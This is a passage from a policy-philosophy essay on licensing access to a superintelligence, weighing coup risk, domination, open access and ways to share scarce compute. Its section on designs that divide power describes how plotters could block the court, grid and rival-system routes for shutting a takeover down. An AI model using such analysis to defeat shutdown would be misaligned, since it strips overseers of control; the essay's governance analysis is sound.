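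Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups, let auditors check them for secret loyalties, protect them from tampering, and share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. They recommend that governments have more than one branch oversee the leading projects, set rules for their own use of AI, buy military systems from more than one supplier, and avoid a single national AI project unless other risks make it necessary. They also want these rules in place early, while nobody knows who would gain from breaking them.

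The system's refusals would help against a licensed customer but much less against a developer who could retrain it, so the audits matter more than they might seem to. Sharing capabilities with several parties is compatible with licensing, because it requires only that more than one powerful organisation has access, which is far less than open access.

### Power that nobody uses

On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, people without a licence have a complaint even if no licence holder ever plans a coup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates Pettit with republicanism, a tradition that values political liberty most and understands it as independence from arbitrary power. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143*, Pettit defines domination as having "a power of interference on an arbitrary basis" over another person.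 Roughly, the powerful person can interfere without having to justify it or consider the other person's interests.

The usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still depends on his goodwill and has to keep him happy. A journalist would be in a milder version of this position if nothing but a licensed firm's good character stopped it from reading her files.

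Better screening only selects kinder masters, so it doesn't answer this objection. It would help if the journalist or her representatives had some control they could use against the firm, such as a record of its requests and a court that will hear her complaint. On Pettit's view, a coercive law need not dominate people if they share control over it on equal terms, so a licensing law could pass his test if the public could really contest and change it.

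Some philosophers deny that the mere power to interfere with people is enough to make them unfree. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never use takes away very little freedom. Thomas Simpson objects that a large enough group of neighbours could always overpower any one person, so nobody could ever be free if the mere ability to interfere made people unfree.

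Simpson's objection is weaker against a superintelligence. A mob needs hundreds of people to agree, and some of them will hesitate or warn the victim. One licensed user might need no one else's agreement. Even someone who judges freedom by the likelihood of interference should worry when interference takes one person instead of hundreds.

Pettit's account does not clearly favour open access either. If everyone had the system, a poisoner could use it to interfere with strangers at will, and the strangers would also be unable to contest that.

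### A licence to use and a licence to rule

Licensing only competent users resembles an old proposal to let only knowledgeable citizens vote. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. In one version, citizens must pass a test of basic political knowledge before voting. Brennan argues that people have a right not to be subjected to high-stakes decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. If a jury ignored the evidence and convicted a defendant, the state would wrong him by enforcing the verdict. Brennan thinks many electorates decide no more carefully than that jury, and that their decisions affect far more people.

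In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others but denies that this gives them a right to rule. A doctor may know what a patient should eat without having any authority to impose that diet. For Estlund, political authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A test to identify them might also favour some groups in ways nobody has noticed, and correcting for known differences, such as race or income, would not remove those biases.

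Brennan replies that democracy also forces decisions on people who reasonably object to them. He thinks that if every system faces such objections, a society should choose the least unjust one.

A licence to use a tool does not give its holder a right to command other people. If a licensed laboratory designs a drug, patients can still refuse to take it. Estlund's objection therefore has little force against licensing surgeons or virologists. Brennan's argument even supports a test for virologists, because one careless experiment could impose a serious risk on people who never agreed to it.

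Holding a licence is more like governing when the people affected can't refuse. If a police force used the system to decide whom to watch, or a ministry used it to write benefit rules, the licence would help its holder govern. An agency's competence would be a reason to let it use the system, but would not settle who should decide what the agency did with it. The law could keep these questions separate by stating that a licence permits its holder to use a system but grants no additional public authority.

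Having a vote would not be enough protection if licensed users could dominate politics without any formal authority. People without a licence would be choosing among policies that licence holders had designed, after campaigns that licence holders had run. This is a strong reason to let everyone use the superintelligence for ordinary political research and writing.

### The case for access by all

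Zuckerberg first set out his alternative in July 2025, in an essay called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that served their own goals. He wrote that other companies would direct superintelligence centrally and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He also promised to be careful about which models Meta made open source.

Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay develops this idea into a theory of safety. He argues that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone. Someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win a bad case, he says, but he expects trials to be fairer than they are today if everyone has one. He makes the same argument about hacking and business, and concludes that people with competing interests will keep one another in check.

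The lawyer example works because a court lets both sides answer and has a judge decide between them, but when someone releases a virus, nobody gets a comparable chance to respond. Zuckerberg says biological risk calls for humility because there are few precedents, and he would mainly control physical materials and speed up the approval of treatments. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples emerged, but that might be too late for an epidemic.

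Access for all would also be unequal. Meta plans free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power, so a rich company could run far more copies than a family. Zuckerberg also wants defenders to have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models, and he would consider giving the government a temporary advantage with new capabilities. These exceptions are sensible, but in making them he accepts that some users should have privileged access.

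In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman proposes first solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company ...". He would leave users free within broad limits, as OpenAI proposed in 2023, and those limits could include a licence for a few dangerous tasks. In its April 2026 principles, OpenAI also opposes concentrating power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Altman has since worried that fear of losing control of AI might lead people to give up too much liberty, SiliconANGLE reported in August.

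In 2023 Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued against licences for AI developers, and his reasoning applies to users too. He argued that because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, regulators will let most people use it only through a narrow service, while people inside the companies keep full access. He expected everyone who wants power to then try to join those companies, control the regulator or steal the model. He thinks a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world.

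He would regulate risky uses instead, and require disclosure before anyone connected AI to sensitive infrastructure. If a desktop DNA printer could make a dangerous germ, he would secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job, but a smaller one than restricting all the world's computers. Part of his case was that society had time to learn, and he cited a forecast of less than a 1 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2043. Few people would defend that forecast now.

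In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) prefers a plural world, in which almost everyone has a capable AI, to one with a single all-powerful AI. He expects the plural world to be messy and imperfect, as democracy is. He says that competition between several closed developers already reduces the danger of monopoly, and that open weights reduce it further. He would also like developers to have their AIs check one another's.

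Naam would change his mind if there were evidence that an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk. That test leaves out the case where licensing users makes most sense, which is when the model does what a murderous person asks. Rod Deyo commented under Naam's first essay that diversity is not automatically good, and asked readers to imagine a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

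Others think the choice between a few holders and everyone is false. Daly's *The Future is for Everyone Meta* lists other options, including independent audits, liability and rules for high-risk uses. Platformer criticises Zuckerberg for treating monopoly as the danger when recent incidents raise the question of whether anyone can control these systems. Aguirre told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to human replacement, and called for a pause on advanced AI development.

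Even if everyone can log in, the company that owns the servers can decide what each person may do. *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that AI systems are moving into ever larger data centres and warns that concentrated power could be the "default path". Publishing the weights would prevent a company from cutting people off, but it would also end any control over misuse.

### Why more holders also means more danger

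*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by strong default end liberal democracy, because people would keep their liberties only if whoever controlled it allowed them to. But giving it to everyone creates other dangers. If attack is easier than defence, one bad actor can do catastrophic damage. Many superintelligent agents with different goals might also fight wars, take revenge, or threaten torture to force others to give in, then carry it out. Screening users for murderous intentions would not prevent these conflicts, since they could start between users who all had defensible aims.

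A balance of power also protects only those who hold some of it. Dickens points out that farmed chickens will not get superintelligent assistants.

Dickens describes a gradual route to wide access. Everyone first gets an assistant that is smart but not superintelligent. Developers then make an improvement small enough that the new system could not defeat all the old ones combined. They give the new system to everyone and repeat the process. A developer that kept a new system for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, which it would lose.

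A simple calculation shows how small the steps would have to be. Suppose a developer has a share c of the world's computing power, and its new system gets g times as much out of each chip as the old one. The rest of the world is still stronger as long as

g × c < 1 − c

A developer with a fifth of the world's computing power could get up to four times as much out of each unit as others do without outweighing everyone else combined. Zuckerberg considers the possibility that a self-improving system could get 100 times as much. A developer with only 1 percent of the world's computing power would then slightly outweigh everyone else combined. He answers that several companies might reach that point together, and that companies like Meta should build enough capacity to keep most of it working on people's own goals.

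The calculation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that many weak systems add up to a strong one and that their owners would cooperate. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote, even though strong players advised them.

Dickens gives the gradual route a 1 to 10 percent chance of working and would prefer a treaty against building dangerous AI. The gradual route would also need a treaty, chip monitoring and some way to switch off a cheater's data centres, so it might be no easier than a pause.

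Issuing fewer licenses reduces misuse, as the earlier risk estimates showed, and makes a mass attack less likely, but it gives each remaining user more power over everyone else.

The conflict is less severe if we count users separately from independent controllers, meaning organisations that run their own copy and that nobody else can switch off. A million customers of one company do little to stop it from seizing power, whereas a few equally strong rivals might. Suppose that over a decade each controller has a 10 percent chance of being willing to seize power and a 1 percent chance of causing a mass disaster through theft, accident or a rogue employee. An attempt to seize power succeeds only if more than half of all controllers join in. These figures are invented, and all the chances are assumed to be independent. The table uses odd numbers of controllers to avoid ties.

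| Independent controllers | Seizure of power | Mass disaster | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

On these assumptions, three or five controllers are best. If each had only a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, seven or nine would be best. Most of the protection against a seizure of power comes from the first few rivals, so a society may be able to avoid a monopoly without opening access to everyone.

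The advantage of having five rival controllers depends on their independence. If one government could command all five, the chance of a seizure would go back up to 10 percent while the chance of a disaster stayed at 4.9 percent. The combined risk would be about 14 percent, which is worse than with a single controller. A handful of rivals might also cooperate to keep everyone else poor, a risk the table omits.

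### Designs that divide power

The simplest middle design is to license many organisations with opposed interests. A licensor could give licences to unions as well as employers, to opposition parties' researchers as well as ministries, and to small companies as well as large ones. This would greatly limit economic and political advantage, provided each group could afford to use its licence. It would offer less protection against force, because a union with a superintelligence could not match an army with one. It would also increase the number of people able to misuse the system, so it suits general abilities better than the design of pathogens.

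For the most dangerous tasks, a society could let only public bodies use the system, and require several approvers to agree to each request. A health agency that wanted to design a virus for vaccine research might need agreement from a scientific panel, a judge and a committee that included the opposition. If each approver wrongly approved one abusive request in ten, and their mistakes were independent, all three would approve only one in a thousand. But if each also wrongly refused 5 percent of good requests, about 14 percent of them would fail. Joint approval is also slow, and a governing party that had appointed all three approvers would meet very little resistance from them.

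Keeping logs that courts and legislatures can open takes less time. The logs would let an opposition committee find out whether the interior ministry had asked for profiles of protesters, and they would give Pettit's journalist some evidence for her complaint. An independent body would have to keep a copy so that the provider or the ministry couldn't alter them unnoticed. Zuckerberg's proposal conflicts with such logging because he wants a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what a user does. That privacy makes sense for a person's diary or medical questions, but it would remove the main check on abuse by a police force or a licensed virologist.

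Logs help only if somebody acts on them in time. After a successful coup, the new rulers would control the courts that were supposed to read the logs.

Limits on political and military tasks would act earlier. Licences could forbid holders to profile voters, track opponents or run weapons, and the system could refuse such requests from everyone. Refusing to help plan a coup should be fairly uncontroversial. Other limits would be much harder to define, since a charity's appeal and a party's propaganda use the same skills. Governments would also want exemptions for their armed forces, and might have good reasons if a hostile state had a similar system. Those exemptions would go to the bodies best placed to seize power, so they need joint approval and logs more than any other use.

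How well these designs work together depends on whether one group could disable them all. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* discusses the old practice of dividing an army into rival forces to prevent coups, and argues that the equivalent for AI is useful only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control.

A society might have three ways to stop a licence holder who is trying to take over. A court could order the provider to cut off access, the legislature could order the electricity company to disconnect the data centre, or a rival holder could defend the country's networks with a system that a second provider runs. To block all three, plotters would have to capture at least one party to each, such as the first provider, the electricity company and the second provider. If the rival's system ran on the first provider's servers, capturing the first provider and the electricity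 company would be enough. If the first provider also controlled a power station that supplied the data centre, it could block all three alone.

Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models, because Mark Zuckerberg thinks no one, including himself, should be the sole decision-maker. But he describes Meta as founder-controlled, and a founder with most of the votes can replace directors who disagree with him. The directors' approval would be a real barrier only if he needed the agreement of someone outside the company to remove them.

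## Sharing the benefits and the system's limited time

People can benefit from a superintelligence without having permission to use it. For example, a licensed laboratory might use it to design a medicine that unlicensed patients take. So a society that refuses people a licence still has to decide what share of the benefits they get. It also has to decide whose tasks the system does first, because the system may not have time for every task, even if all of them are harmless.

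### When receiving the results is enough

The best-known test for unequal arrangements is the difference principle, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Applying it means comparing an arrangement with the possible alternatives, not with the past. Suppose the poorest people without a licence had $30,000 a year before the one-day system existed and have $60,000 under licensing, because they get part of what the system produces. Licensing still fails if the poorest would have had $70,000 under open access, after subtracting the harm from misuse. A licence required only for dangerous tasks might pass if it left them with $75,000.

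Rawls thought that other things mattered besides income. He ranked fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle, and thought people shut out of a position could rightly complain even if they benefited from the work of those who held it, because they would miss the chance to develop and use their own abilities. An architect who lost her work to licensed competitors could make the same complaint, however large her share of the proceeds.

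Agency matters too. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as people's capacity to pursue the goals they value in the way they want. Someone who only receives the system's results has no say in which problems it works on. If licensed researchers all chose to work on common diseases, a patient with a rare disease could have access to every medicine they developed and still have no treatment for it.

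A partial remedy is to let unlicensed people order work from licensed operators, as clients of licensed security firms already can. This would not satisfy someone whose career was in virology, but it would give most people what they wanted from a restricted field. Receiving the results therefore seems enough if the licence covers only dangerous tasks and people can request some of the work, but it isn't enough if the licence covers the whole system, because people would then need someone else's help with almost everything they did.

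### How scarce the system's time might be

Suppose the one-day system can run 100,000 tasks at once and each takes a day. It would then complete 36.5 million tasks a year. If 100 million people shared it equally, each would get one task every 2.7 years. A hundred companies that each kept a thousand tasks running would use all of its capacity.

More computers would help. If capacity doubled every year, after five years each person could have about 12 tasks a year. But people would also find more to ask for, and companies might want thousands of tasks a day. Meta's essay on superintelligence for everyone accepts that computing power will always be finite, however intelligent AI becomes.

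A task helps many more people when its result can be copied and shared. If 1 percent of the system's time went to work on problems that affect everybody, such as developing vaccines and repairing common software, that would be 1,000 tasks a day, and everyone could share the results. Having a personal turn matters more for a lawsuit or a business plan, because the result is of little use to anyone else.

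### Five ways to share out the time

The table compares five methods, using 36.5 million tasks a year for 100 million people and assuming a market price of $10,000 a task.

| Method | What a person gets | Who gains most | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | As many tasks as they can afford | Rich users, and whoever receives the $365 billion a year | A rich person's whim outbids a poor person's emergency |
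| Lottery | A 36.5% chance of one task a year | People with little money or influence | Trivial tasks beat urgent ones |
| Equal tradable shares | About a third of a task a year, worth $3,650 | People who would rather have the money, and buyers who can use more time | People in debt sell cheaply and a few buyers collect the shares |
| Need | A task if their problem is serious enough | People with urgent problems | Officials have to rank problems, and applicants exaggerate |
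| Public priority | The results of shared projects | Anyone who can use those results | Officials choose projects that make them look good |

AI companies mostly allocate access by price. At an investment conference in March 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company expected to sell intelligence "on a meter", like water or electricity, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports. According to The Blaze, he warned that in a shortage, either it would go to rich people or society would plan its use centrally, which he thinks almost always goes badly. He proposes building more computing power. Meta says its planned auction will direct capacity to what people collectively find most valuable. Daly rightly objects that an auction gives capacity to whoever pays the clearing price. An auction does, however, discourage people from using time on things they barely want.

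A lottery gives everyone the same chance, but its results are unequal. If each person had a 36.5 percent chance of winning each year, about 10 percent of people, or 10 million, would win nothing in five years. A rota would guarantee everyone a turn, but a patient with cancer might die before theirs came.

Altman suggested a version of equal tradable shares in 2024. TechSpot reports that he told a podcast everyone might get a slice of the computing power of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, instead of a basic income. They could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. According to Weeks, he said in 2026 that he believed in a universal basic income less than he once had, and proposed collective ownership of computing power, company shares or something else.

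Shares of this kind would suit a licensing scheme well, because a share entitles its owner to some of the system's time, while a licence determines which tasks the owner may run. Even someone who failed a licence test could own a share. She could use it for ordinary work, assign it to a licensed laboratory that studied her disease, or sell it. Her share would give the laboratory some reason to listen to her, which it would not have if she only relied on charity.

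If people can sell their share of the system's time, they may sell it for too little. When Russia privatised its state companies in the early 1990s, the government gave almost every citizen a voucher. Many people sold theirs for very little, and much of the country's industry ended up with managers and a few rich investors. A society could reduce this risk by letting people sell this year's time but not future years'. Epoch AI mentions a similar limit on borrowing against future payments from AI wealth, like the American rule against borrowing against Social Security.

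Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, objects that Altman's plan would give a single private company too much control. Frazier wants Congress to buy AI time in bulk and give every American a monthly allowance to spend with any certified provider. The money would come from a charge on the largest providers' revenue or from the fund that already subsidises broadband. Users could leave a bad provider for another, but this would not protect them if only one company had a one-day system. In that case, the law would have to guarantee the allowance and regulate its terms directly.

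Allocation by need has a discouraging precedent. In the early 1960s a hospital programme in Seattle had too few kidney dialysis machines, so a committee of mostly lay people chose which patients would be treated and probably live. The members considered factors such as income, marriage and churchgoing, and critics accused them of favouring people like themselves. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it, which largely removed the need to choose. A committee for the one-day system could at least publish its criteria and leave out social worth, but it would still have to compare needs as different as those of a sick child and a town with a failing water supply.

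Astronomers have a better method for choosing public projects. They compete for time on the Hubble telescope by submitting proposals, which other scientists rank without knowing who wrote them. This works when experts can compare the proposals, but they could hardly rank a treatment for deafness against a cheaper battery. Elected representatives would have to divide the system's time between fields first.

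A mixture seems better than any single method. Suppose a fifth of the time goes to public projects, three tenths to equal shares and half to an auction. Public projects would get 20,000 tasks a day. Everyone would get a personal task about every nine years, or more often if neighbours pooled their shares. The auction would raise $182.5 billion a year, enough to pay everyone $1,825. These proportions are only an example, and some of the public time should be for emergencies, which can't wait for the next round of proposals.

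### Who can afford the best models now

Few people pay for AI today, and those who do are richer than average. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments by 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, 2.9 percent paid for at least one major AI service, and nearly all of them spent $30 a month or less. People earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as people earning under $50,000.

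That gap is smaller than one might expect, and free versions narrow it further, but their use is limited. In June, Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI let free users send its default model 10 messages every five hours before moving them to a weaker one. Income also differs among the users of different services. In Epoch AI's surveys in spring 2026, 80 percent of Claude's weekly users lived in households with incomes of at least $100,000, compared with 60 percent of ChatGPT's and 37 percent of Meta AI's. About half of American adults live in such households. Only 201 of the respondents used Claude, but the difference is too large to be chance.

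Egan and colleagues expect competition to hold prices down and leave consumers with much of the benefit, unless one company's models become much better than the rest. A licensed one-day system would be that exception. Its owner could charge far more than $30 a month, and the licence would keep cheaper equivalents off the market, so today's prices are a poor guide to its price.

Giving everyone access to the same model would not give them equal power. Sharp and colleagues distinguish between whether people can get AI agents at all, how good those agents are, and how many each person can run. A bank with a thousand tasks a day would have much more power than a family with one task every 2.7 years, even though both had a licence.

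### Tasks that take from other people

Some tasks, unlike curing a patient, are valuable mainly because other people can't have them done. Suppose two people are in court over $100,000, and each has an even chance of winning. If one of them uses the one-day system and raises her chance to 80 percent, she gains $30,000 on average and her opponent loses $30,000. If he uses it too, the odds return to even. At $10,000 a task, each is then $10,000 worse off than if neither had used it, and the system has used its time for two tasks on a dispute over money that already existed. The judgment might be more accurate, which would be some benefit.

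Auctions handle these tasks badly because each side would pay up to $30,000 and outbid a family who could raise only $5,000 for a medical search. Trading and bidding for contracts are often similar. An investor who uses the system to predict a share price profits mostly at the expense of whoever trades with her, though prices may become slightly more accurate. A builder helps the taxpayer by using it to find a cheaper way to build a bridge, but not by using it to guess a rival's bid.

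Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026) that when both sides of a lawsuit get better tools, they tend to fight harder. Digital documents could have made it cheaper to exchange evidence, but lawyers used the extra material to burden their opponents. This is a problem for Meta's argument that trials will be fairer if everybody has a superintelligent lawyer, because fairer trials might still use up an enormous amount of the system's time. But giving the system to people who have no lawyer could do a lot of good. Frazier notes that having a lawyer lowers a person's chance of removal in immigration proceedings by 35 percentage points.

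Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when one side has a better agent. The company had AI agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees, and in some runs it randomly gave people either its best model or its smallest. The median price was $12, and for the same item, the better model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals as equally fair, and of the 28 who had each model once, 11 preferred what the weaker one got them. People who lose out this way may never complain, so a regulator can't rely on complaints to find the problem.

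Other experiments found smaller or different effects. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2 percent more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that a more capable buyer's agent did not necessarily win more for the buyer, because stronger models tended towards balanced deals. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people who didn't use the AI delegate did better on average than those in the same games who did, apparently because the AI proposed trades that were good for both sides. These results are encouraging for ordinary commerce, where a deal can help both parties. They are weaker evidence about a lawsuit over a fixed sum, or about an opponent as far ahead as a superintelligence would be.

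*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two possible remedies, letting agents deal only with others of similar ability and providing free basic services, but suggests that a solution will not come easily. Courts could more simply require anyone who uses the one-day system in a case to pay for the same number of tasks for the other side. The woman in the example would then pay $20,000 and her chance of winning would stay at 50 percent, so she would have no reason to use the system. Both sides might still agree to use it if it could settle the case quickly.

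### What Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn would require

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, try to say something about fair shares without first settling which theory of justice is right. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change what people want, whatever their politics. For the distribution of benefits, they arrive at three criteria:

- Universal benefit. Everyone alive during the transition should get a share, because everyone bears the risk. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but could die if it goes wrong.
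- Epsilon-magnanimity, where epsilon is the mathematician's name for a very small quantity. When a tiny fraction of a society's wealth would pay for basic welfare and other widely acceptable aims, it should pay for them.
- Continuity. The change should be orderly, and should not concentrate wealth and power, or reshuffle who holds them, more than necessary.

They add that most people don't know who will end up with the system, and would rather be sure of a decent share than gamble on a huge one. They think the same is true of power, and that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a one in ten chance of controlling ten people's lives. This supports leaving everyone some control over the system's work as well as a share of its products.

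The earlier example with 300,000 licence holders gives rough numbers for the universal benefit criterion. It had a 0.3 percent yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people. That is 30,000 expected deaths a year, or $300 billion at $10 million per death. A yearly fee of $1 million per licence would raise that amount, enough to pay each of the world's 8 billion people $37.50 a year. If other measures stopped all but one in 200 attacks, the fee would fall to $5,000 and the payment to about 19 cents. So when a licensing scheme works well, compensation for risk alone is almost nothing per person, and most of what people without a licence receive would have to come from a share of the gains.

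Epsilon-magnanimity could provide much more, but only after enormous growth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 percent of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if output were 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, which requires about six doublings. That would take about six years if output doubled every year, as they think possible, but about two hundred years at the past century's growth rate for output per person. Because the wealth might arrive after their deaths, a government can't use it to compensate the people it excludes today.

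The continuity criterion can also conflict with itself in a licensing scheme. If the licensor prefers established hospitals and companies, this limits reshuffling because the people at the top mostly stay there, but it also gives them an even larger share.

### What licence holders owe in return

A fee is the simplest duty to enforce. A flat fee would be negligible for a drug company but could keep out a volunteer who maintains free software. A fee based on revenue would be fairer, and the licensor could waive it for anyone who gave the results away.

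Money doesn't help someone who needs a service that only licence holders can provide. English law long required innkeepers and carriers to accept any traveller who could pay a reasonable price, partly because a stranded traveller had nowhere else to go. Licensed hospitals could have a similar duty to treat unlicensed patients, and licensed security firms could have a duty to check small clinics' software. A public fund could cover those who couldn't pay. The regulator would have to set the price high enough that licence holders wouldn't do the work badly or give up their licences.

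Publishing results would spread the benefits furthest and, when the system's time is scarce, avoid repeated work. If ten companies secretly ask for the same battery, the system solves one problem ten times. A short delay before publication would still give some reward to whoever had the idea. Astronomers who win time on the James Webb telescope usually have the data to themselves for at most a year before it becomes public. Some results are too dangerous to publish, such as the design of a virus made to test a vaccine. In that case, the laboratory could publish the vaccine and let the licensor's experts check the rest.

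### People in other countries

If all 8 billion people shared the 36.5 million tasks a year equally, each would get one about every 219 years. For most people in countries without the system, a fair share would therefore have to be a share of its results, at least at first.

In poor countries, even today's AI mostly helps a small group of people. A year of OpenAI's $200-a-month subscription costs more than the average annual income in Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan or Haiti, according to the newsletter *Artificial Intelligence for the few*. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses records of Claude conversations to estimate which occupations save time with AI. In developing countries, almost all of the value came from a small group of professionals, who make up less than 5 percent of workers in Tanzania, for example. By early 2026, this concentration was falling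 in nearly half of the countries. The Center for Global Development notes that the gap in use between rich and poor countries seemed to be shrinking for ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025 but was growing in Microsoft's more recent data.

Philosophers disagree about how much rich countries owe poorer ones. Rawls did not apply the difference principle between countries, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he asked only that richer societies help struggling ones build decent institutions. Others, such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, think the principle should apply worldwide. The risk argument avoids much of this dispute. A country that runs a dangerous system imposes a risk on foreigners who never agreed to it and can't vote against it, so it owes them something even on a modest view of international justice.

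Rules that restrict access by nationality, such as the US government's June 2026 restriction on two Anthropic models, shut out foreign hospitals as well as foreign spies. A country with such a rule could let a licensed firm use the system on a foreign hospital's behalf and send it the results.

Another way to share the gains is to tax use. *Position* (2026) points out that the chips and the leading companies are in a few rich countries, which can tax them, while everyone else has to rent access. It argues for taxes based on how much people use AI, which would benefit both groups. A country with no data centres could still collect money when its citizens used the system, although the tax would make access more expensive for people who can barely afford it.

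Promises to share are unreliable when the goods are scarce. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing covid vaccines, aimed to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half, largely because rich countries had bought up the early supply. A treaty could instead reserve a fixed part of the system's time for countries that don't have their own, and let them choose the tasks. The country hosting the servers could still break the treaty, so the other countries would want copies of the results as soon as each task finished.
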